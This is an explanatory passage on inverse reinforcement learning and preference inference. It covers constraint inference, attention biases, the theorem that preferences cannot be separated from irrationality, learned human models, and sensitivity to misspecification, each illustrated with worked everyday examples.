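Suppose an office worker climbs the stairs every day because the lift requires a pass she doesn't have. An observer who doesn't know about the pass starts out thinking it equally likely that she is indifferent between the lift and the stairs or that she dislikes the lift by 3 units. With $\beta = 1$, someone who disliked it that much would take the stairs 95% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who was indifferent. After 20 days, the observer puts the odds that she dislikes the lift at about 400,000 to 1, although she would take it if she had a pass.

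A person may not know that an action is unavailable until she tries it, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who walks to a closed café. An observer who thinks the café is open may see her turn back at the door and infer that she decided against a drink. To infer that she wanted one, he has to know both that the café was closed and that she expected it to be open.

Some behaviour isn't chosen. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in videos might record the blow as a choice, and an IRL method using those labels would treat it as evidence of what the pilot values. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords. An IRL method might infer that she wants to reset them.

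### Finding the ban that explains a detour

Constraint inference infers which actions are unavailable to a person. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the observer knows the reward function. The observer then looks for the states, actions or features of the surroundings that would best explain the person's behaviour if they were off limits.

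In their model, a path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

if the set of bans $C$ allows it, and zero otherwise. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the paths that $C$ allows. A ban that rules out attractive paths makes $Z(C)$ smaller, and so makes the remaining paths more likely. The best ban therefore rules out as much as possible of what the person would otherwise have done, without ruling out anything she did.

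Suppose a woman walks to the station each morning and has only three routes. The shortest goes through a courtyard and takes two moves. The other two follow a street to the north and a street to the south, and each takes four moves. Every move carries a penalty of 1.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| North street | North street | North street |
| **Home** | Courtyard | **Station** |
| South street | South street | South street |

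If nothing is off limits, the observer expects her to go through the courtyard on 79% of mornings and take each street on 10.7%. But over ten mornings, she takes the north street six times and the south street four times. These ten walks are about 5 million times as likely if the courtyard is off limits, because each street then has a probability of 50%. The observer concludes that she isn't allowed through the courtyard.

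Larger problems may have many bans, and checking every combination would take too long. Scobee and Sastry's method adds bans one at a time, choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stops when another ban would improve the fit too little. They prove that the bans chosen this way rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the method found bans on places, movements and types of ground. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and an observer can't detect a ban on something people have no reason to do.

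Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room. They learned the reward function from walks through the empty room, then looked for bans that would explain walks around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as off limits.

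Another weakness is that the method requires people never to break the rule. If the woman is late one morning and runs through the courtyard, the method can no longer infer that the courtyard is off limits.

### A ban or a dislike

Another explanation fits the woman's walks almost equally well. Perhaps anyone may use the courtyard, but she dislikes it enough to lower the utility of going through by 8. She would then use it on only 0.1% of mornings, and the ten walks would be 99% as likely as they are under a ban.

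*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) deals with a case in between, in which breaking a rule brings a fixed penalty. It calls these rules soft constraints. If a sign in the courtyard warns of a fine worth 8 to her, she will behave exactly as she would if she disliked the courtyard by 8.

The explanations make different predictions if circumstances change. The table shows how often she would use the courtyard:

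| | Ban she always obeys | Ban with a fine of 8 | No ban, but a dislike of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The owner lets everyone use it freely | 79% | 79% | 0.1% |
| Nothing changes, but someone pays her 10 to use it | 0% | 96% | 96% |

Opening the courtyard shows whether she dislikes it, and offering her money to break the ban shows whether she treats it as absolute. An assistant that mistook the ban for a dislike would keep sending her the long way round after the courtyard opened. If she treated the ban as absolute, the assistant might also advise her to break it whenever the reward was high enough.

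Researchers disagree about whether learning constraints requires a separate method from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a broad class of constraints, learning the constraint is equivalent to ordinary IRL with an added penalty. In their experiments, this simpler method did as well as or better than earlier constraint methods.

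Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning a penalty takes less data but may lead to unsafe behaviour in a new environment, and that transferring the constraint itself reduces this problem. For instance, if roadworks raise the cost of both streets from 4 to 14, a planner with a learned penalty of 8 will go through the courtyard, at a total cost of 10, while a planner that had learned the ban would still go round.

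Some rules can't be expressed as a penalty. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves this for rules that limit how often something happens on average. Suppose the woman may use the courtyard on at most half of all mornings. If she plans perfectly, she uses it on exactly half. To explain this with a penalty, an observer has to set it at 2, which makes the courtyard and the streets equally good. But then using the courtyard every morning is also optimal, which breaks the rule. A neighbour who would save six moves by using the courtyard would need a penalty of 6, so no single penalty explains both people's behaviour.

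### Bans that are too broad

An observer can explain almost any behaviour by assuming that the person couldn't do whatever they didn't do. If the woman had taken the north street on all ten mornings, assuming that she could use neither the south street nor the courtyard would make her walks 1,024 times as likely as assuming only that she couldn't use the courtyard. But she may have got into the habit of going north.

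In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem by watching people do several tasks under the same rules. If the woman walks down the south street to a bakery on Saturdays, the observer knows the street isn't off limits. The courtyard may still be off limits if she avoids it on every trip where it would save her time.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to problems too large for a list of squares by learning a function that represents the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A simulated planner finds the best route under the bans inferred so far. If this route goes somewhere the person never went, the method bans that place and the planner tries again, until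 its behaviour matches hers.

These methods may still learn something other than the rule the person had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised version of them learns to avoid every state from which failure is inevitable. Suppose a driver's only rule is not to hit a tree, and her car needs 20 metres to stop from full speed. If she can't steer around the tree, she has to brake at least 20 metres away, so the observer never sees her closer than that at full speed and infers that driving there at full speed is forbidden. That ban is too strict for a car with better brakes and too lenient for the same car on ice. To transfer the rule safely, the observer needs to separate the rule about the tree from the driver's stopping distance.

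Many methods also need examples of unsafe behaviour, or have to explore and risk causing it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that uses only safe examples to learn how the system moves. The method then generates hypothetical nearby actions that would have earned more reward, and treats the fact that the person didn't take them as evidence that they are forbidden. It learned constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also work from fixed datasets, though only in simulation.

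Most of this research assumes that the observer knows the reward function. Liu and colleagues explain that otherwise, different combinations of rewards and constraints could account for the same behaviour. Constraint inference is therefore most useful when the person's main aim is obvious. If the observer didn't know that the woman was going to the station, he couldn't tell whether she took the north street to avoid the courtyard or to visit a shop.

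Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't require knowledge of the rewards. It treats any mixture of the safe behaviours people have demonstrated as safe, which guarantees safety under their assumptions. But it can be too cautious when the demonstrations cover only a few kinds of behaviour, and it doesn't infer what the people wanted.

### What a driver notices

A driver may know how her car handles and be free to steer round a patch of ice, yet drive over it because she didn't notice it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer from a person's actions which parts of a scene she took into account.

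In their human model, the driver selects a set of objects, $C$, and plans as though nothing else were there. The probability that she selects a particular set is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{\,V(s,\pi_C)\;-\;|C|\;+\;H(C)}$$

The first term, $V(s,\pi_C)$, is the actual reward she can expect from following a plan based only on those objects. The second is a penalty of 1 for each object she keeps in mind. The last, $H(C)$, is her bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. For instance, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not. The observer adds up the probabilities of her actions under every set she could have selected, and looks for the biases that make those actions most likely.

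Biases are hard to detect when ignoring an object would be disastrous. Suppose that taking a patch of ice into account increases a driver's expected reward by 6, and taking a parked car into account increases it by 60. If considering each object takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of reward, an unbiased driver notices the ice 99.3% of the time. With a bias of −10 against ice, she notices it only 0.7% of the time. But with a bias of −50 against parked cars, she still notices the parked car 99.99% of the time, so an observer can learn almost nothing about that bias from her driving.

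In their first experiment, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but its estimates for parked cars were less accurate.

They then tested whether standard IRL could explain inattention as a preference. A simulated driver who tended to ignore ice made 100 trips, crossing two icy squares between cones about equally often. The IRL method started with the driver's true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and the amount of random noise. Even its best explanation predicted that the driver would use one icy square and largely avoid the other, and would sometimes fail to reach the goal.

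This shows that a plausible-looking set of preferences can't always account for inattention, but Banerjee and colleagues chose the scene to make that point and allowed only two kinds of bonus. If they had allowed a separate reward for every action in every square, IRL could have matched the driver's behaviour using Rawat and Rust's trick with logarithms, but the match would have lasted only until the ice moved.

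For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers who each paid attention to only one other vehicle at a time. The drivers differed in how much they favoured vehicles in certain directions, or vehicles approaching them. The method recovered these biases reliably from 12 minutes of driving per driver.

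Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. The drivers whose attention it inferred were all simulated, although the other vehicles followed the paths of real traffic. The simulated drivers also chose what to notice only once, at the start of each scene, whereas a real driver would probably look again if a car braked suddenly.

They also assume that the observer knows the driver's rewards, so the method can't attribute her behaviour to unusual preferences. If she saw the ice and drove over it because she was late, the method would probably infer that she tends to overlook ice. A warning system based on that inference would keep alerting her to ice she had already seen.

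## Learning how a person errs instead of assuming it

Most of the methods so far assume a particular kind of error, such as inattention, a short horizon or a false belief, but people may err in ways that nobody has thought to model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove that observers cannot work out both what a person wants and how she errs without further assumptions, however much of her behaviour they see.

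### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Mindermann and Armstrong divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her errors, so it is a human model that the observer doesn't know. If $\pi$ is the policy she follows, a planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour whenever

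$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a woman always takes cake when someone offers her cake or fruit. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever she values most | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever she values least | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, she loves cake. In the second, she prefers fruit but always picks the wrong thing, and in the third, she has no preferences. An assistant meant to please her would buy cake in the first case and fruit in the second, but could not help her in the third.

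The same three explanations exist for any behaviour, however complicated. The observer can assume a rational planner and give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. He can assume an anti-rational planner and reverse the signs of those rewards. Or he can assume an indifferent planner and build her whole policy into it. Since the indifferent planner ignores rewards, he can replace the zeros in its table with any other numbers, so every reward function is compatible with every behaviour.

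This leaves an assistant with little protection against serious mistakes. Suppose the rewards for cake and fruit can each be anywhere from −1 to 1. If an assistant always serves cake, and cake is worth −1 while fruit is worth 1, the loss is 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the largest possible expected loss to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

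### Why watching her elsewhere doesn't help

If a person plans perfectly, an observer can learn more by watching her in different surroundings. The woman with the umbrella, for example, takes it whenever the chance of rain is above 22%. An observer who finds this threshold can calculate how much she minds getting wet. Mindermann and Armstrong cite earlier work showing that an observer who could watch a perfect planner in every possible environment could determine her rewards, up to changes of scale that don't affect her preferences.

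But an anti-rational planner can have exactly the same threshold. Suppose the woman enjoys carrying an umbrella (+1) and enjoys getting wet even more (+5), but always chooses whatever gives her the lowest total. She will also take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 22%. In general, any planner $p$ has an opposite, $-p$, which treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. It follows that

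$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

in every environment. No change in the weather can distinguish a woman who plans well and hates rain from one who plans terribly and loves it.

The other explanations can also account for new observations. If the cake eater orders fruit when she has to choose a week ahead, she could be discounting hyperbolically, or she could be a rational planner who values both taking cake today and ordering fruit for next week. Rawat and Rust's trick with logarithms failed in new weather, but Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so he has no new situation in which to test his explanation. At the gym, by contrast, the observer knew exactly how each woman planned and was uncertain only about her rewards.

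### Why simplicity may not help

An observer who looks for the simplest explanation may still choose the anti-rational fruit lover, even though it seems far-fetched. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and show that the three bad explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be.

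Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman would do is 1,000,000 bits long. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function also reproduces her behaviour. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. But adding an instruction like "ignore the rewards and do this" turns the original program into the indifferent planner. If that takes 200 bits, the indifferent pair is 1,000,200 bits long, at most 300 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. The rational and anti-rational pairs need only slightly different additions.

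A difference of 300 bits is tiny compared with a million, but it can matter a great deal in a Bayesian calculation. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so the observer would overwhelmingly favour the true pair if it were 300 bits shorter than its rivals, and reject it if it were thousands of bits longer. The proof doesn't establish whether the true pair is shorter or longer.

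Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true pair is much longer, because a realistic planner has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to specify the size of each such effect, whereas the indifferent planner just reproduces the resulting purchases. Mindermann and Armstrong add that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive them from behaviour.

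These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the behaviour alone. If the woman's behaviour does come from a planner working on a reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain that pair. The indifferent planner would then be slightly longer, because it would have to include the true pair and an instruction to ignore the rewards. The best argument against this is that the true pair also determines which of her choices are mistakes, and the behaviour alone doesn't seem to contain that information. Years of failed attempts to extract it are some evidence for the conjecture, as Mindermann and Armstrong say, but not a proof.

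Their result about opposite preferences is better supported. A program that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest, and reversing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't make the list longer. So even if the true pair is the simplest, another pair of similar length has exactly the opposite preferences.

All these comparisons depend on the programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore consider only languages that can express the basic constructions briefly. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple doesn't solve it either, because the greedy planner is about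 as simple as a planner can be, and a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as a reward function can be. Introducing Armstrong's plainer account of the result, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to the methods used in machine learning to keep models simple, but he still considers the proof a reason to doubt that those methods would be enough.

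### What the theorem leaves open

People constantly infer one another's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's preferences.

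The number of assumptions needed is disputed. A reader of Armstrong's account gave the example of using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If the observer assumes that people generally don't want to stab themselves, this one choice counts against the anti-rational planner. The reader thought a few such obvious assumptions would rule out most of the dangerous explanations. Armstrong replied that any particular explanation is easy to reject, but there are a great many others, and an observer who adds enough assumptions to exclude them all has in effect written the answer by hand. Neither gave a worked-out list of assumptions, so the exchange doesn't settle how many are needed.

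Evidence about what the person is thinking might also help. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong describe a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and matches Bob's bet. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. Perhaps Alice wants to win money, and calculates from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infers from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact negatives of each other.

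If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability, and a human brain has no such labels. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That works only because they already assume that someone who bets when she knows she will lose probably wants to lose.

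The same uncertainty affects judgements about manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes a woman who used to eat fruit switch to cake. She may be rational and value cake once she has seen the advertisement, or she may still prefer fruit but have had her planner changed by the advertisement. A company that chose the first explanation could count her purchases as evidence that it had served her well.

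### Training a network to plan like the person

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. In their example, a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

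Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for the person's planner instead of choosing one bias in advance. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what she will do in each square. Its design imitates the repeated calculation a perfect planner would use to find the value of each action, but training can change the details to match her errors. The observer can also use the network to infer her rewards. He starts with a guess, works out how a small change in each reward would affect the predicted actions, and adjusts the rewards until the predictions match what she did.

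Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner could do that too. They therefore add one of two further assumptions, each with its own method:

- **The observer knows the rewards in some tasks.** The network learns the person's planner from those tasks, and the observer then uses it to infer her rewards in the others.
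- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on simulated people in grids of 196 squares, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Six of the simulated people made no random errors: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one who underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one who overestimated it. Six more planned in the same ways but made random errors, because they chose their moves by the Boltzmann rule.

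Each method had 8,000 examples of a person's complete policy. In the first method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned. The table averages their results within each group of six:

| Observer's model | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
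|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network trained to choose by the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both learned planners did better on average than either network with a fixed model, but much of the improvement came from handling random errors. For people without such errors, assuming perfect planning worked as well as learning. Picking the better of the two fixed networks for each person would average 86%, the same as the second method. The strongest evidence that learning can capture systematic errors comes from the two hyperbolic discounters with random errors. The first method earned about 99% for both, while the better fixed network earned 77% and 75%.

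The last row shows how much the observer loses by using a network. Five of the six people without random errors had systematic biases, yet an exact calculation that ignored those biases earned 96% on average, compared with 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from approximate planning. They suggest combining what researchers already know about human biases with some flexibility to learn the rest, at least until better networks are available.

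They also tried the second method without first training the network to plan well. The rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the possible total, yet this version predicted people's actions better than the others. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of actions on maps with new walls, compared with 64% when training began near optimal. Mindermann and Armstrong's problem therefore arises in practice as well as in theory. The network found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour well, but the rewards were almost useless for helping the person.

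The tests involved no real people. Shah and colleagues consider the assumption that someone has the same biases in many tasks very strong, since people often have special rules of thumb for particular activities. A real person would also be unlikely to provide anywhere near 8,000 complete policies. Most of the simulated people were fairly close to optimal, so the tests provide little evidence of how the second method would handle someone who makes large mistakes.

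### People who are still learning

Shah and colleagues' simulated people never improve, but a real person may make mistakes because she hasn't yet discovered what works or what she likes. Someone who has just joined a film service might try every genre before she finds that she prefers thrillers. An observer who treated all her choices alike would overestimate her taste for everything she tried at the start.

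Earlier methods make detailed assumptions about how a person improves. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that she changes her policy in the direction that increases her reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that her learning rate is small and known to the observer. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from weaker assumptions about where her learning leads. They give mathematical results but no experiments.

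Their first assumption is that her *regret* per choice vanishes over time. Regret is the difference between what she would have earned by always taking the best action and what she actually earned. After $T$ choices it is at most

$$\max_{a^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a^*) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t) \;\le\; f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T)$ is the square root of $T$, for instance, she can lose up to 10 units over 100 choices but only 100 units over 10,000, so her average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

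An observer can then identify good actions by assuming that her most recent action is the best one. His recommendations repeat her choices one step late. Rewards here run from 0 to 1, so he loses no more than she does, apart from a possible loss of 1 on his first guess. His total loss is therefore at most $1 + f(T)$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this rule to tasks with many states by copying her latest action in each state, and give a bound of $f(T)$ plus 1 for each state. But that bound fails if a mistake can't be undone. Suppose her first move is through one of two doors that lock behind her. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to nothing. She picks the right door, so she has no regret. An observer who has to recommend a door before she moves may pick the wrong one and lose that reward at every later step.

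Even with a single state, an observer can't learn anything reliable from a person's vanishing regret about the actions she doesn't take. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using someone who always does the same thing. Suppose a woman watches a thriller every night and never a comedy. Thrillers may be worth 1 to her and comedies 0, or both may be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case. The observer's safest guess is halfway between, 0.75 for thrillers and 0.25 for comedies, but this is wrong by 0.25 for each genre however long he observes her. He knows that thrillers are a good choice, but he can't predict whether she would mind if the service ran out of them.

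*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) has a similar limit in online advertising. It assumes that advertisers learn to bid with little regret, and infers a set of possible values for each advertiser instead of a single one. An observer who can intervene may be able to learn more. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies an observer who pays people according to what they do and tries to infer their preferences from how they respond. For example, if the woman switches to comedies for a payment of 0.1, she can't have valued thrillers much more than comedies, but if she still watches thrillers when a comedy would earn her an extra 0.9, she must value them much more.

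### Learning towards a Boltzmann policy

The second assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is that the person always chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using her own estimates of the rewards. These estimates become accurate over time, in the sense that their total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. Unlike the thriller fan, she continues to choose worse options occasionally, and how often she does is evidence of how much worse she considers them.

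The observer records the share of her choices so far that went to each action, $p_t(a)$, and calculates

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Subtracting the average sets the rewards' total to zero, since adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change her behaviour.

Suppose a new viewer picks her first 30 films at random and happens to get ten each of thrillers, comedies and documentaries. After that she picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. With $\beta = 1$, she really values thrillers 1.95 more than documentaries. After 130 films, she has watched about 80 thrillers and 20 documentaries, so the observer estimates this difference as 1.39. After 1,030 films, the estimate is 1.86. The observer never has to work out when she stopped experimenting, because her early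 choices make up a shrinking share of the record.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks to zero in this way, provided that no action becomes vanishingly rare. If the total error in her own estimates grows with the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every action, and it is weak for actions she rarely takes. A genre she picks once in a thousand films loosens the bound a hundred times as much as one she picks once in ten.

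| What the observer wants to learn | Regret vanishes | Choices converge to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| A good action | Possible with one state | Conjectured |
| Her eventual probability of each action | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible in general | Possible once she has tried them all |

The "conjectured" entries are bounds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect to hold but haven't proved. An observer with accurate values for every action can already choose a good one, so the conjectured bounds would mainly give him better guarantees when some actions are rare.

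The formula is Rawat and Rust's logarithm trick. In a task with a single state, the Boltzmann assumption justifies it because the action frequencies reveal the rewards. In a task with several steps, the same calculation gives each action's value in the current environment, including the value of everything that follows, so it still fails when the environment changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise that an observer may need rewards that lead to good behaviour in other environments, but leave this for future work.

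They also acknowledge that a person would need perfect estimates to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, which doesn't fit what researchers know about bounded rationality. If the chess beginner never learned to see the trap, the observer would still misread him under either assumption about learning.

### What each method takes for granted

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for lasting mistakes by assuming that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. The observer keeps every reward function under which each person stays within their limit. If someone always eats cake and loses at most 0.1 in reward per meal through her mistakes, then fruit can be at most 0.1 better than cake. If a second person with the same tastes and limit always eats fruit, then cake can be at most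 0.1 better than fruit.

Each extra person can narrow the set of possible rewards but never widen it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that imperfect people can together reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to following it, as long as their behaviour is varied enough and the limits on their losses are tight. But a reward function that values everything equally always remains in the set, so the observer needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. The observer also needs a way to set the limits, even though the losses are measured in terms of the rewards being inferred.

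All these methods rule out the perfectly anti-rational fruit lover, but a more realistic case separates them. Suppose a woman would rather eat fruit but gives in to cake at every meal:

| What the observer assumes | What he concludes |
|---|---|
| She plans the same way in tasks where he knows her rewards | She prefers fruit, if she gives in to temptation in those tasks too |
| She plans almost optimally | She probably prefers cake |
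| Her regret vanishes with practice | Cake is at least as good for her as fruit |
| Her choices converge to a Boltzmann policy | She prefers cake, though he can't say by how much |
| Her mistakes cost at most a stated amount | She may prefer fruit, but by no more than that amount |

Only the first assumption lets the observer learn that a person regularly acts against her own preferences, and it requires him to know beforehand what she wants in some tasks. An experimenter can arrange this with a game like Mouselab, but someone who patiently collects points in the game may still give in to cake, and the observer would then conclude that she preferred to eat it.

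## How far a slightly wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

No model of how people err will exactly fit a real person, so it matters whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Two groups have studied this mathematically and seem to disagree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that this can happen but expect it to be rare.

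### When a wrong model does no harm

The formal theory starts with Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the observer assumes the human model $f$, but the person really follows $g$. If her true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward function $R_h$ that would explain it:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The assumed model is *robust* to the real one if every $R_h$ he could settle on is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is. (The model must also give an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and be able to account for any policy the person might follow.)

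Skalse and Abate use two standards for treating reward functions as equivalent. The weaker standard requires the same policies to be best under both functions. The stronger one requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a woman values cake at 3, fruit at 2.5 and bread at 1, and an observer infers 3, 1.5 and 1. His inference meets the weaker standard, because serving cake every day is the best policy under both sets of values. It fails the stronger one, because she prefers fruit every day to alternating between cake and bread, which averages 2, and he concludes that she prefers alternating.

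They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if three kinds of change can turn one into the other. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. The last is *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

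$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a person who gains 90 reward on entering a state and loses 100 on leaving it one step later is no better or worse off, so these rewards give her no reason to change her behaviour.

### What the standard models tolerate

The table shows which errors each model can survive if the observer has unlimited data:

| Assumed human model | He still finds the best policy if | He still finds the full ranking if |
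|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann choice rule | She sometimes takes every action, but takes the best one most often | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple condition is known | Only her degree of randomness is wrong |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who assumes $\beta = 2$ when it is really 1 infers rewards half their true size.

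The Boltzmann rule has a broad tolerance in the middle column. The paper's Alignment Forum summary, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. If the woman chooses this way, picking at random 10% of the time, she eats cake at 93.3% of meals and fruit and bread at 3.3% each. The observer correctly concludes that she likes cake best, but wrongly concludes that she likes fruit and bread equally.

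*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises these results more bleakly, as showing that an incorrect human model almost always produces an incorrect reward function. That is fair if the whole ranking has to be right, but too strong if only the best policy does. However, the guarantee for the best policy doesn't cover the cases that matter most for this subject, where the person's most frequent action isn't the best one. The chess beginner falls into the same trap every time, and Alice puts off her paper on eight days out of nine.

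If the person's policy would leave the reward function uncertain even under the correct model, no incorrect model is guaranteed to identify it either. This doesn't conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that too short a horizon can improve predictions, because they studied observers with little data.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Suppose a woman can swim on her way to work or go straight there. Swimming gives a reward of −4, then a reward of 6 one step later because she feels better. Going straight to work is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.85, so swimming is worth −4 + 0.85 × 6 = 1.1, and with $\beta = 1$ she swims on 75% of mornings.

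The observer knows $\beta$ but thinks her discount factor is 0.9. He will accept any pair of rewards that makes swimming worth 1.1 at that factor:

| | Reward for the swim | Reward a step later | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true rewards | −4 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| A modest fit | −4 | 5.67 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| An extreme fit | −94 | 105.67 | 1.10 | −4.18 |

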